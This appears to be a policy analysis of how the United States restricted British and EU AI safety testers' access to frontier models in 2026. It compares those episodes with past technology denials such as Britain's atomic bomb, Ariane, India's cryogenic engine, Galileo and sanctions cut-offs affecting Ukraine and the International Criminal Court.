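AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in early September, according to a Cabinet Office spokesperson. Yet a senior US official told Politico that the policy had been for the US to review "every new frontier model" first. The two statements are compatible if American testers had finished with GPT-6 Astra before AISI received it, or if the request to OpenAI came later. They are harder to reconcile if the White House had already told both companies to withhold everything from Britain.

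On 22 September Anthropic launched Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly linked the White House request to these models, which would mean AISI missed the chance to examine three more systems before release. AISI could still buy access once the models were on sale.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its position. According to Butcher's summary of the report, AISI had regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, described the change more narrowly, as allowing developers to share models with AISI without offending the administration. Developers with this permission may still decide not to share a model.

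The often-quoted figure of 17 days runs from the Politico report of 24 September to the Telegraph report of 11 October, and measures how long the public knew about the request. Mythos 5.1 had been out for 40 days by the time of the reported reversal, and any pre-release testing would have started before its release. The 40-day figure is more useful to a testing body because it covers the time customers were using a model the body had not examined.

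The reversal came before Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were released in November, and the October reports cannot show whether AISI received either model before its release. A later AISI result would show this only if the institute or the developer stated when access began. Anthropic's published assessment of Mythos 5 included AISI's pre-release findings, so a developer's launch documents are the first place to check.

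### ENISA's wait for Mythos 5

The EU Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA), which helps member states protect their networks, wanted Mythos for its ability to find software flaws. According to Chatham House, Anthropic offered the EU access in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the export order removed it days later.

ENISA began testing Mythos 5 on 10 September, 93 days after the model's release. By then Anthropic had released its successor, which ENISA could not use. The export controls account for less than a quarter of the delay, since 72 of the 93 days came after the Commerce Department had lifted them.

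Neither side has fully explained the delay in public. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* observes that developers are reluctant to give the EU AI Office access because it is a regulator. ENISA does not supervise AI models, but a developer might still worry about what the agency would share with other EU bodies. ENISA also had to wait for Anthropic and the US government to agree on which foreign partners could have the model.

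The delay left ENISA without any version of Mythos 5 for three months, while American companies were using the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems. AISI, by contrast, lost the chance to examine particular models before release.

### Security precaution, protectionism or a single dispute

The US government's stated reason in September was to secure American systems before partners received the models. A model that is good at finding software flaws will find them in American networks too, and each additional organisation with access is another place from which the model or its findings could leak. These risks support a short delay while American agencies finish their review. They do not explain why the White House set no public time limit, or why the reversal reportedly followed lobbying by a British minister rather than the end of a review.

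British officials suspected protectionism, according to the Financial Times. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London policy organisation, expected more of it, and called any British AI strategy that relied on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". The reasoning, according to TNW, is that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and may see a British-led network of testers as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thought the loss extended beyond Britain because AISI has more capacity than its American counterpart. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, concluded that governments should make testing compulsory.

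Others read the events as exceptions. IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, argued that the June order was probably not aimed at Europe. In its view, officials wanted to stop a model they considered unsafe, and export control was the only legal tool available. Americans did lose access to the models too. Some observers suspected that the administration had singled out Anthropic, because the two were in a legal battle after the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk.

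A quarrel with one company could explain what happened in June, but not in September, when the White House made the same request to OpenAI. TNW suggested in mid-September that the next launch would show whether Mythos 5.1 was an exception. The next launches came on 22 September, and according to Kelly, AISI was to miss those too, which makes a one-off decision by Anthropic a less likely explanation. A settled American policy of excluding Britain also seems less likely, given the October reversal. The evidence best fits a US government that wants access first and decides case by case how long others must wait.

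These episodes ended without anything to prevent another. The Commerce Department can reimpose the June controls, and Kessler told Congress that companies now know the agency has "tools at our disposal" if they do not take part in the voluntary scheme. CEPA, a Washington think tank, noted that the June controls came without warning or a transition period. The September request became public only through the press.

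The table counts each duration from the date of release, order or first report, as marked.

| Episode | Trigger | Notice | Duration | Exemptions | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A reported way round Fable 5's safeguards | None for users | 18 days from the order to the end of controls; 19 days until Fable 5 returned | From 26 June, over 100 US organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff, for Mythos 5 only | New safeguards and undertakings to the US government |
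| Mythos 5.1 withheld from AISI | No public reason from Anthropic; probably the White House request | None in public | 40 days from release to the reported reversal | Approved US organisations | The reported reversal removed the White House's objection; date of AISI's access unclear |
| White House request to keep new models from AISI | US wish to test models and secure its own systems first | None in public | 17 days between press reports; true start unknown | None known; AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra in early September | Reported reversal after British lobbying |
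| ENISA's delayed access to Mythos 5 | The June order, then long talks | None for the order | 93 days from release, 72 of them after controls ended | US organisations had access first | Anthropic gave access to Mythos 5, but not to Mythos 5.1 |

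## Past denials after which states built their own technology

The interruptions of 2026 lasted weeks or months. If one lasted for years, a middle power might consider building its own frontier models, as states have done with other technologies. Britain built an atomic bomb and India built a rocket engine after a state or supplier refused them the technology. European governments built a launcher because of conditions the United States imposed, and a navigation system partly because of what the United States might do in the future.

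A domestic substitute would help a testing body less than it helped these governments. The British bomb did the same job as an American one, but AISI could not learn what Anthropic's next model can do by testing a British one. The older cases still help in judging how long a substitute takes to build, what speeds up the work, and whether a state that builds one regains access.

### Britain's atomic bomb

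British scientists helped to build the first atomic bombs under an agreement that Churchill and Roosevelt signed at Quebec in 1943. On 1 August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, often called the McMahon Act, which barred American officials from sharing information about nuclear weapons with any other country. Britain lost access to American designs, production methods and test results, including some that its own scientists had helped to produce.

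Congress did not write the Atomic Energy Act to target Britain. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes nearly a year of drafts and negotiation, and a central question was how much control the military should have over nuclear technology. Most members of Congress did not know that the Quebec agreement existed. The law made no exception for Britain as a wartime ally, just as the export order of June 2026 made none for allied testing bodies.

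Britain started with a good deal of knowledge. About two dozen scientists from the British mission had worked at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, including William Penney, who later led the British project. They knew the plutonium design the United States had used at Nagasaki and followed the same basic approach. Britain also had uranium from joint wartime purchases, and Canada later supplied some of the plutonium.

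A small group of ministers decided in January 1947 to build a bomb. The Labour government had spent roughly £100 million on the programme by the time it left office in 1951, without telling Parliament what the money was for. Britain tested the bomb off the west coast of Australia on 3 October 1952, with a yield of about 25 kilotons, according to Atomic Archive's *Britain Goes Nuclear*. The test took place six years and two months after the Act.

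Britain would probably have built a bomb anyway. Ministers had approved an atomic research establishment in October 1945 and a reactor to make plutonium that December, months before Congress passed the law. Prestige also mattered. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, told colleagues in October 1946 that he wanted a bomb with a Union Jack on top of it. American help would presumably have made the bomb quicker and cheaper to build, so the denial had more effect on timing and cost than on the decision to build it.

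The break was also less complete in practice than in law. Automatic Ballpoint's *Underground Testing* (2010), an essay on a personal blog, argues that close cooperation continued unofficially for the whole twelve years. That may be too strong, but there were official exchanges too. In January 1948 the two governments agreed to share some technical information, and the United States got a larger share of the uranium supply. After Congress relaxed the law in 1954, American officials could tell Britain the size and weight of American bombs so that British aircraft could carry them. They still could not share information on weapon design, which Britain wanted most.

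The treaty that reopened nuclear cooperation between the United States and Britain was signed on 3 July 1958 and took effect on 4 August (UK Parliament, *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain*, 1958).

There is good evidence that Britain's own weapons helped bring this about. According to a history study published by the European Space Agency, one argument behind Britain's decision in June 1954 to build a hydrogen bomb was that the country needed one to have any hope of influencing how the United States used its own. Congress's 1958 amendment later allowed the fullest exchange only with a country that had already made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons, and Britain was the only ally that qualified.

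The timing suggests another cause, the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Three weeks later President Eisenhower promised the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, that he would ask Congress to change the law. Britain first tested a hydrogen bomb successfully on 8 November, two weeks after that promise. British officials told the historian John Baylis that many American scientists, officials and politicians shared Eisenhower's view that the 1946 Act had been a mistake, and had worked with the British to get rid of it. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Mutual Defense Agreement* mentions both the years of negotiation and the progress of the two weapons programmes as factors.

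Britain's nuclear capability was necessary for the 1958 treaty but not sufficient. France tested a bomb in February 1960 and did not get a comparable exchange of weapon designs. Britain also had supporters in Washington and happened to ask when Americans felt vulnerable. AISI's technical strength similarly gives Washington a reason to work with it, but did not prevent the September request.

Britain came to rely more on the United States after 1958. By 1961 the Royal Air Force had a British-built version of an American hydrogen bomb. In April 1960 the government cancelled Blue Streak, its own ballistic missile, and chose an American air-launched missile called Skybolt. The United States cancelled Skybolt in December 1962. Britain had no missile of its own to return to, so it bought American Polaris missiles for its submarines and paid a 5% surcharge towards their development.

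British submarines began patrolling with American Polaris missiles in 1968 and with their successor, Trident, in 1994. Britain builds the submarines and warheads and controls their use, but it draws the missiles from a shared stock in the US state of Georgia, where Americans service them. The Trident Commission, an independent cross-party inquiry, judged in 2014 that the British force would probably last months rather than years without American cooperation.

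### Symphonie and the Ariane rocket

Blue Streak became the first stage of Europa, a satellite launcher that several European governments developed together in the 1960s. France and West Germany planned to launch Symphonie, their pair of communications satellites, on the Europa II version. That rocket broke up about two and a half minutes into its first flight, on 5 November 1971.

*A History of the European Space Agency* (Krige and Russo, 2000), the official history, reports that an inquiry found no one had held overall technical authority for the rocket. The inquiry estimated that another 21 to 27 million accounting units (a common budget currency, originally worth one US dollar each) could make it ready to fly again. France and Germany, the two main contributors, instead agreed to stop the programme in April 1973, when the next rocket was already on its way to the launch site in French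 Guiana.

The two countries now needed someone else's rocket. The United States never flatly refused to launch the Symphonie satellites, and it was willing to launch them unconditionally if they were purely experimental. In September 1972 NASA said that if the owners wanted to keep the option of commercial use, they would need either American support or the approval of two-thirds of the members of Intelsat, the international organisation that ran commercial satellite communications. Just over half of Intelsat's capital was American.

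The United States had already changed its assurances once. In October 1970, a State Department letter led European governments to believe that only a two-thirds vote against a satellite could block its launch. A second letter, in February 1971, required a two-thirds vote in favour. American satellite and aerospace companies had lobbied for the change. A 1965 presidential directive, slightly relaxed in 1967, also barred agencies from giving technical help that would significantly encourage foreign communications satellites.

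France already had many of the parts for a replacement. CNES, the French space agency, had flown a small launcher called Diamant in 1965. In September 1972 its engineers proposed a larger rocket, which later became Ariane. They took the first stage from Europa III, a planned successor to Europa II. They based the second stage on the first, with the same materials and a single Viking engine, and added a third stage whose engine was already well into development. The design didn't depend on a technical breakthrough, which kept down the cost and the risk of delay.

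CNES first estimated Ariane's cost at 1,700 million francs before tax, plus 10% for contingencies. Europa III would have cost more than 3,000 million. The 1973 draft agreement allowed 2,472 million francs, or 445 million accounting units, including contingencies. The final cost is less certain. *Ariane 1*, an entry in an enthusiasts' encyclopedia, gives 2 billion ECU (the forerunner of the euro) in 1986 prices. French prices more than tripled between 1973 and 1986, so inflation may explain much of the difference.

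Governments approved Ariane at the end of July 1973. It first flew just under six and a half years later, on 24 December 1979, according to ESA's *40 years of Ariane* (2019). That was too late for Symphonie, the satellite project that had prompted Ariane's development. The Soviet Union, the only other possible supplier, could not offer a launch before 1976, and in June 1974 France and Germany accepted the American conditions. The satellites were launched from Florida in December 1974 and August 1975. The contract limited them to experimental and humanitarian use, according to Badenoch's *The unfinished Symphonie*.

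Historians disagree about how much the American conditions mattered. France had wanted a launcher long before Symphonie. CNES's *Ariane turns 25* (2005) lists the expertise to build one among the agency's main objectives when it was founded in 1961. Venditti (2019) stresses industry, arguing that European countries could not compete in an American-dominated aerospace market without pooling their resources. But André Lebeau, a former head of CNES, thought the Ariane programme could never have been approved if the United States had sold the two Symphonie launches without special conditions.

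Lebeau had a personal interest in this account, but Krige and Russo also find that how the United States handled the Symphonie talks gave French supporters of a launcher a crucial argument. Other governments drew different conclusions from the same American statements. Britain expected the United States to launch any satellite Europe was likely to need. West Germany came to think that a launcher cost too much for the very few satellites the United States would refuse to launch.

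Germany and Britain eventually joined because the deal also covered their own projects. Germany got a laboratory to fly on the American Space Shuttle, Britain got a maritime satellite, and France paid for most of the rocket. The American conditions probably made the difference, but they would have had little effect without the French engineers' plan and the bargain over contracts.

Ariane gave Europe its own route to orbit and became a commercial success, with over half of the satellite market in the 1980s, according to ESA. A founder of Arianespace, the company that sold the launches, recalled in Via Satellite that European government missions alone were too few to sustain production. Arianespace therefore had to find customers around the world, and one of the earliest orders for the rocket came from Intelsat. European governments had also agreed to prefer a European launcher as long as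 it cost no more than 125% of the American price. A national AI model would likewise need customers beyond a testing body, which is too small to sustain it alone.

Europe later came to depend on American launchers again. In 2023, with Ariane 6 delayed, the European Commission signed a €180 million deal with the American company SpaceX to launch European navigation satellites, according to The Parliament Magazine's *The EU's space ambition has a rocket problem*. Ariane 6 first flew in July 2024, but European firms carried out just seven launches in 2025, compared with 193 from the United States. CSIS's *Strategic Ambition vs Structural Dependency* warns that relying on American space capabilities leaves Europe vulnerable to shifts in US foreign policy.

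### India's cryogenic engine

India also benefited from the French work on engines. In the 1970s the Indian space agency, ISRO, sent engineers to France and gained the right to build its own version of the Viking engine, which now powers the second stage of India's GSLV rocket. For the third stage ISRO wanted a cryogenic engine, which burns liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen stored at very low temperatures. These engines can put heavier satellites into high orbits but are hard to build.

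In January 1991 ISRO agreed to buy two such engines from Glavkosmos, the Soviet space export agency, for a reported 2.35 billion rupees. The price included the technology to make more of them in India. The United States objected that the deal broke the rules of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among supplier states to restrict missile technology. In May 1992 the United States imposed two-year sanctions on both organisations.

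In July 1993 Russia agreed to drop the technology transfer. That September it signed agreements that opened the commercial launch market to Russian rockets and brought Russia into the American space station programme. Indian critics thought the missile argument was weak, because an engine that must be fuelled with supercold liquids just before launch is poorly suited to a weapon. They suspected that the United States wanted to keep out a cheap competitor.

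India had deliberately chosen a supplier outside the United States, but American pressure still reached it. A middle power that plans to fall back on another country's AI developer should check what the US government could offer or threaten to make that developer refuse access.

Under a revised contract, Russia still sold ISRO seven finished engine stages, but not the knowledge needed to make them. India flew six of these between 2001 and 2010 while its engineers worked on a replacement. For a testing body, the closest equivalent to these stages is a stored copy of an open-weight model.

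The Indian government approved the replacement in April 1994 with a budget of about 3.36 billion rupees, then a little over $100 million. The full cost was probably higher. In November 2007, the new stage passed a ground test that lasted as long as a full flight. On its first flight, in April 2010, a fuel pump stopped soon after ignition and the rocket was lost. The second flight succeeded on 5 January 2014, more than 20 years after Russia withdrew the technology.

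India had some help with the design. ISRO engineers had worked with their Russian counterparts before the transfer stopped, and the Indian engine uses the same type of combustion cycle as the Russian one. Accounts differ on how many drawings reached India. The engineers could also study the finished Russian stages and use them to test the rest of the rocket in flight.

The United States caused only part of the delay. In 1994 Indian police arrested the head of the cryogenic project on spying charges that federal investigators later found to be false. The United States added new restrictions after India's nuclear tests in 1998. Even without these setbacks, India would have needed years to master the engine.

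India would very likely have built the engines even without the denial, which took away a faster way to get them. It had always meant to make them itself. It had launched a satellite on its own rocket in 1980, and it signed the 1991 contract to learn the technology as much as to buy hardware.

India can now launch many of its own satellites, but not all of them. A larger Indian cryogenic engine first flew to orbit in 2017. In July 2025 a GSLV with the Indian engine launched NISAR, a radar satellite built jointly by ISRO and NASA, so the United States relied on the technology it had tried to block for a major mission. But in November 2024 India paid SpaceX to launch a communications satellite that was too heavy for Indian rockets.

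The engine was still useful after two decades because satellites of about two tonnes still needed launching. Frontier AI changes much faster. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that better algorithms alone halve the computing needed to reach a given level of performance roughly every eight months, and that the hardware and energy cost of training a frontier model has grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016. A determined state can therefore afford to build a model as good as last year's best, but it will still be behind the frontier.

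### GPS and Galileo

For years the United States deliberately made the civilian signal of GPS, its satellite navigation system, less accurate, to within about 100 metres. It stopped in May 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. It never cut Europe off, but Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the possibility of denial was enough to make allies and rivals build their own systems. They put the combined cost of the European, Russian and Chinese systems at tens of billions of dollars.

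Fear of denial influenced European leaders. In December 2001 the French president, Jacques Chirac, warned that Europe risked becoming a vassal of the United States if it did not build Galileo, its planned navigation system. The same month the US deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, wrote to European defence ministers to object to the project. EU transport ministers released the main development money in March 2002.

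But the European Commission had also promoted Galileo as an industrial project. It expected the system to create jobs and win Europe a share of a growing market, and a study it commissioned in 2001 forecast benefits worth several times the cost. The original plan was to spend about €3.4 billion on development and deployment, with private companies paying about two-thirds of deployment costs, and to begin service in 2008.

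The companies would not take on that risk, partly because GPS was free. When the partnership collapsed in 2007, the EU took over the full cost of deployment. That decision is the best evidence that the EU valued autonomy for its own sake, since the commercial case had just failed to attract investors. The evidence is not conclusive, because European aerospace firms and the governments that supported them also stood to gain from public contracts.

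The EU budgeted €3.4 billion for satellite navigation for 2007–2013 and about €7 billion for 2014–2020. These sums include some operating costs and EGNOS, a separate European system that improves the accuracy of GPS. Galileo began initial services on 15 December 2016, eight years later than planned and nearly 15 years after ministers released the development money.

Europe already had the expertise to build Galileo, with satellite manufacturers, atomic clock makers, experience from EGNOS and, through Ariane, its own launch site. Surrey Satellite Technology, a small British company, built the first test satellite in about two and a half years for €28 million. Disputes over money and management delayed the programme more than missing technology did.

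The delay did little harm because GPS kept working throughout. A testing body that waits until it loses access will not have that advantage, so it should build and try out its fallback while it still has normal access.

Galileo gives EU governments a secure service that the United States does not control, but Europe had to make concessions to Washington. Under an agreement of June 2004, it moved its planned secure signal away from the American military one so that US forces could jam Galileo in a war zone without jamming their own signal. Britain helped build Galileo but lost access to the secure service after leaving the EU.

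Galileo's main benefit to ordinary users is a second source of positioning. When its services failed for about six days in July 2019, most people noticed little because their phones also used GPS. If the United States denied access to GPS, the same phones could still use Galileo.

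## Past cut-offs that ended in renewed supply, partial replacement or a dropped substitute

Losing access to a foreign technology does not always lead to a home-built one. Britain planned to replace Galileo's secure service, then dropped the plan. Ukraine and Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, got their American services back within days. The International Criminal Court replaced some of its American software before the United States sanctioned the whole court. Ukraine, Nayara and the court all relied on services that a supplier could switch off remotely, so their position was closer to an AI testing body's than to that of a state waiting for a rocket engine.

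### Britain's dropped satellite navigation plan

Galileo's secure service is an encrypted signal for the armed forces, police and other government users. According to the British news site Reaction, the EU was willing to let Britain keep using the signal after Brexit, but not help develop the system. Britain rejected those terms, so it lost access partly by its own choice.

In August 2018 the British government committed £92 million to assessing options for its own satellite navigation system, according to the Aerospace Corporation (2019), an American research organisation. The money paid for studies and outline designs, not satellites. By the end of March 2020 the programme had cost about £45.5 million, according to a ministerial answer in UK Parliament's *Global Navigation Satellite Systems* (2020). Official figures in The New World's *Government wasted £64 million on post-Brexit GPS scheme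 before it was abandoned* put the final bill at £64 million, less than the better-known £92 million that ministers had set aside.

Building the system would have cost far more. *UK government reboots independent GPS plans* (Tyson, 2020) gave the cost as £5 billion. Academics quoted in the University of Sussex's *Academics propose UK alternative to Galileo at just 3% of the cost* estimated about £7 billion. Britain's annual space budget was then £370 million, so even the lower figure was more than 13 times that budget.

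The government ended the programme in September 2020. The UK government's *Government to explore new ways of delivering 'sat nav' for the UK* (2020) gave value for money as the reason, saying a Cabinet Office study had found that ministers needed to examine more options first. It also acknowledged that Britain was "entirely dependent on foreign systems" for satellite navigation, and cited an estimate that sustained disruption would cost the economy £1 billion a day. At that rate, preventing one week of disruption would cover the cost of a £7 billion system. Ministers must have thought such a week very unlikely, or expected something cheaper to give enough protection.

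Britain has since divided smaller sums among several backups, which together do not fully replace Galileo. RNT Foundation's *New UK Space Strategy has lots on Resilient PNT* describes the 2026 plans, which include eLoran, a navigation and timing signal sent from ground transmitters. They also include £205 million for research on quantum navigation and sensing, and £59 million for programmes of the European Space Agency (ESA), which is separate from the EU. The UK Space Agency lists €4.4 million for British work on one ESA programme, a demonstration of ten navigation satellites in low orbit. A government that admits it depends on foreign AI models might likewise decline to pay for a national one and fund only a few partial backups.

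### Ukraine's week without American intelligence

The United States restricted intelligence sharing with Ukraine on 5 March 2025, shortly after pausing military aid. On 12 March the US director of national intelligence confirmed that sharing had resumed, according to Kyiv Independent's *US resumes sharing intelligence with Ukraine, Gabbard confirms*. Ukraine also lost access to commercial satellite images for about six days. *Russia conducts another massive aerial attack on Ukraine overnight* (Haworth, Pshemyskiy and colleagues, 2025) reported that access ended on 6 March, and Kyiv Independent's *Maxar reportedly restores Ukraine's access to high-resolution satellite imagery* dates its return to 12 March.

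The images came from Maxar, an American company, but Ukraine received them through a service that the US government paid for. A US agency could therefore suspend Ukraine's accounts without any dispute between Ukraine and Maxar. A testing body that reached a model through an American agency's contract could lose access in the same way.

The American cut-off was partial. The satellite internet service Starlink stayed on, and American officials said they were still sharing information that could help Ukraine defend itself, according to the Ukrainian news site Euromaidan Press.

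European suppliers could replace only part of what Ukraine had lost. Kyiv Independent's *The Counteroffensive* (2025), an opinion article that draws on interviews, describes what remained:

- **Satellites.** Ukraine had two of its own and one that Germany provided. Maxar could photograph important places every three to four hours, which few others could match.
- **French help.** France offered some assistance, but its satellites specialise in detecting electronic signals.
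- **Ukraine's own sources.** Its forces still had drones and intercepted radio traffic. They used drones to find targets for American HIMARS rockets, which normally rely heavily on American intelligence.

Allies could not fill the gap because they have far fewer satellites. According to the article, the United States has nearly 250 military satellites and the other NATO countries combined have about 50. The pause significantly reduced Ukraine's ability to carry out precision strikes, according to a Carleton University brief, but nobody interviewed for the article thought it was an irreversible catastrophe.

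Supply resumed because of a political agreement. At talks in Saudi Arabia on 11 March, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a month-long ceasefire, and the United States agreed to resume aid and intelligence, Michigan Public (2025) reported. The condition for renewed access was unrelated to how Ukraine used the images. If Washington made a similar demand of a middle power over access to AI models, the head of that country's testing body would have no authority to accept or refuse it.

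*What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) describes how the American company Planet Labs later withheld satellite images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone indefinitely at the White House's request, releasing them only case by case. The White House used the same method against AISI in September. Ukraine's week-long cut-off is therefore a poor guide to how long an informal restriction will last.

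### The International Criminal Court's software

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague prosecutes war crimes and crimes against humanity. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had blocked Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

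Microsoft disputed this. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company had neither ended nor suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Techzine reported that Microsoft had stayed in contact with the court while "disconnecting" Khan's account. Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor* reports that Microsoft argued the court itself had moved Khan's email to Proton. Smith's denial concerned the court as a customer, so it could be true even if one official lost an account. It is still unclear whether Microsoft or the court disconnected Khan.

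On 31 October 2025 the International Criminal Court (ICC) confirmed that it would replace Microsoft Office with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government. Scottish Legal News' *ICC to ditch Microsoft following US sanctions* describes the move as pre-emptive, because the United States was considering sanctions on the whole court.

The court depended on American companies for more than office software. JusticeInfo's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* (2026) lists other products, including an evidence-review system that a Chicago company supplies under a five-year, $2.5 million contract signed in 2022. In early 2026 the court was still using Microsoft, and outsiders could not tell how far the change had gone. By September the deputy prosecutor was confident that the court had protected itself. According to Reuters' *ICC deputy prosecutor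 says court insulated against US sanctions, FT reports* (2026), the court had spent a year overhauling its systems, found workarounds for banking and health insurance, and paid staff months in advance.

The United States imposed the wider sanctions on the International Criminal Court on 9 October 2026, 20 months after those on Khan. *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (Lee, 2026) reports that American companies have six months to end their business with the court, and *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court* (Quell, 2026) includes technology companies among them. But *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (Xinhua, 2026) reports a 180-day licence for activities that keep the court running, which would expire in early April 2027, and a separate exemption for information technology services.

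Despite that exemption, *Tutkijat* (2026), in the Finnish outlet Demokraatti, reported in November that the sanctions were making the court's daily work much harder, partly by blocking Microsoft services. The exemption may not cover every product, or Microsoft may have stopped more than the law requires, which lawyers call overcompliance. The Dutch government had already been talking to the court's suppliers to prevent overcompliance.

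European suppliers may be cautious too. CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026) reported that ProcoliX, a Dutch cloud and email provider, had declined new contracts with the International Criminal Court for fear of American sanctions. This is weak evidence, because CNews is a Russian trade publication and took the story from a state news agency. If the report is accurate, a supplier's nationality protects customers less than they might expect.

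The court's preparations worked best where a finished alternative already existed. It could install openDesk while Microsoft's products still worked and move its files over at its own pace.

### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

On 18 July 2025 the EU added the Indian refiner Nayara to its Russia sanctions list because the Russian oil company Rosneft owned 49.13% of it, according to *When Governments Pull the Plug* (Christakis, 2025). Nayara has about 8% of India's refining capacity. Microsoft, though an American company, then cut off Nayara's email and other services in India, and the refiner could no longer reach some of its own data and tools, S&P Global reported.

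Rediff (2025) dates the cut-off to Monday 28 July and the return of full service to 10am on Wednesday 30 July. In the meantime, Nayara used an Indian email service supplied by Rediff itself, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*.

Nayara had also sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services just before the hearing. Thyagarajan reports in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* that the company then withdrew its petition, so the judge never ruled on whether Microsoft could apply EU sanctions in India, although Nayara said the court had decided the case in its favour. The lawsuit may have led Microsoft to restore the services sooner, but Microsoft was also discussing the matter with the EU, and nobody has published a licence or letter that would show which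 mattered more.

Christakis found no public evidence that the EU had ordered Microsoft to stop or to resume. EU guidance treats services as "economic resources" that companies may not provide to anyone on the sanctions list, and a cautious supplier can find it safer to suspend a customer before checking whether the rules require it. Adobe did much the same in October 2019, when it announced that it would close its services in Venezuela because of an American order, then obtained a licence within weeks. Anthropic's worldwide shutdown in June 2026 also went further than the order required.

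The return of Microsoft's services solved only one of Nayara's problems. The EU sanctions also made shipowners want to end their contracts and forced the refinery to cut production, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). A lawsuit can make a supplier look for a lawful way to continue, but a local court cannot lift another government's order, so a British lawsuit would have been of little use against the June export controls.

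### The cases compared

The table measures time from the denial or first sanctions, except for Ariane, which is measured from NASA's conditions of September 1972, and Galileo, which is measured from the release of development money in March 2002. The last column gives the position ten years after a substitute first worked, or the latest known position if ten years have not yet passed.

| Case | Time until supply returned | Time until a substitute worked | Cost | Dependence ten years later, or now |
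|---|---|---|---|---|
| British atomic bomb | 12 years | 6 years 2 months | About £100 million by 1951 | High: Britain agreed to buy American missiles |
| Ariane | 2 years 3 months, on American conditions | 7 years 3 months | 2,472 million francs planned | Low in the 1980s; Europe bought American launches again in 2023 |
| India's cryogenic engine | Technology never returned; Russia sold finished stages | More than 20 years | 3.36 billion rupees approved; full cost probably higher | Partial: India still buys launches for heavy satellites |
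| Galileo | No cut-off | Nearly 15 years | About €10 billion budgeted for 2007–2020 | Low for EU governments; most phones also use GPS |
| Britain's satellite navigation plan | No known return of the secure service | Never; dropped after two years | £64 million spent; £5–7 billion to build | High: Britain uses foreign systems |
| Ukraine | About a week | Partial substitutes at once; no full one | No public figure; Ukraine accepted a ceasefire proposal | High when supply resumed |
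| International Criminal Court | Unresolved: court-wide sanctions began in October 2026 | Under 20 months for office software | No public figure | Partial; some American systems still in use in early 2026 |
| Nayara Energy | Two days, by Rediff's dates | Interim email within two days | No public figure | Back with Microsoft |

Substitutes arrived quickly only where products already existed, as with email for Nayara and office software for the court. The projects that required new engineering took from six to more than 20 years. In Ukraine and at Nayara, the original supply came back long before anyone could have built a replacement.

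Restored supply did not necessarily make the customer more secure. Ukraine regained American intelligence without any public guarantee against another pause, and the Indian judge only allowed Nayara to return to court if Microsoft stopped service again.

*To maintain access to frontier AI, decide where independence matters most* (2026), an Australian commentary in The Strategist, links the court's troubles to the June export order and argues that access "fails discretely", meaning that a country either has it or does not. The evidence fits this poorly, since Ukraine kept Starlink, the court received licences, and Anthropic's older models stayed on sale in June. The commentary also claims that sanctions had halted some of the court's operations, but a legal scholar interviewed by JusticeInfo thought they had slowed the work without stopping investigations.

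The commentary's argument about bargaining is stronger. It argues that a middle power such as Australia is unlikely to secure reliable access to AI by trading minerals or other assets, because the host state controls something that the middle power cannot get elsewhere. Ukraine's experience supports this, since Washington set the terms on which supply resumed. The commentary therefore recommends that governments decide which capabilities they must control themselves and accept dependence for the rest.

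### Limits of the historical analogy

Half the cases in the table ended with a working national or European technology, but this is not a success rate, because people write more about rockets that flew and bombs that exploded than about plans that ministers dropped after a feasibility study. An organisation that closes may also leave no substitute to write about.

In 2022 the United States and Britain sanctioned the Russian parent company of Amsterdam Trade Bank. Other banks blocked the Dutch bank's accounts, and many of its digital suppliers said they could no longer serve it. It went bankrupt although it was solvent, according to Christakis. Including more cases like this would make self-reliance look like a less common outcome of cut-offs.

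The recent cases may mislead in the opposite direction. The Ukraine and Nayara cases make cut-offs look short, partly because both ended quickly enough for their outcomes to be known. The sanctions on the court are two months old, and it may take years to judge how well its preparations worked.

A threat also differs from an actual cut-off because it leaves time to prepare. Europe built Galileo while GPS still worked, and the court changed its office software while it was still a Microsoft customer, but India lost the engine technology before it had a replacement. A substitute built under threat is therefore little evidence of how well a state would cope with a sudden loss. It is also less clear that the threat caused the substitute, since Galileo had industrial aims too.

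AI models become outdated much faster than rockets. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only 84 days after Mythos 5. At that pace, it would release more than 25 further versions in the time Europe took to develop Ariane after approving it. Even a short denial of access can therefore prevent a testing body from examining a model while the result still matters.

The main difference between these cases and AI safety testing is what the customer wants from the technology. A European rocket could put a satellite into orbit as well as an American one, and any satellite with a good enough camera could have shown Ukraine where Russian troops were. But testing a substitute model does not show how the withheld one behaves, because even a British model with equal scores on every public benchmark might have different weaknesses.

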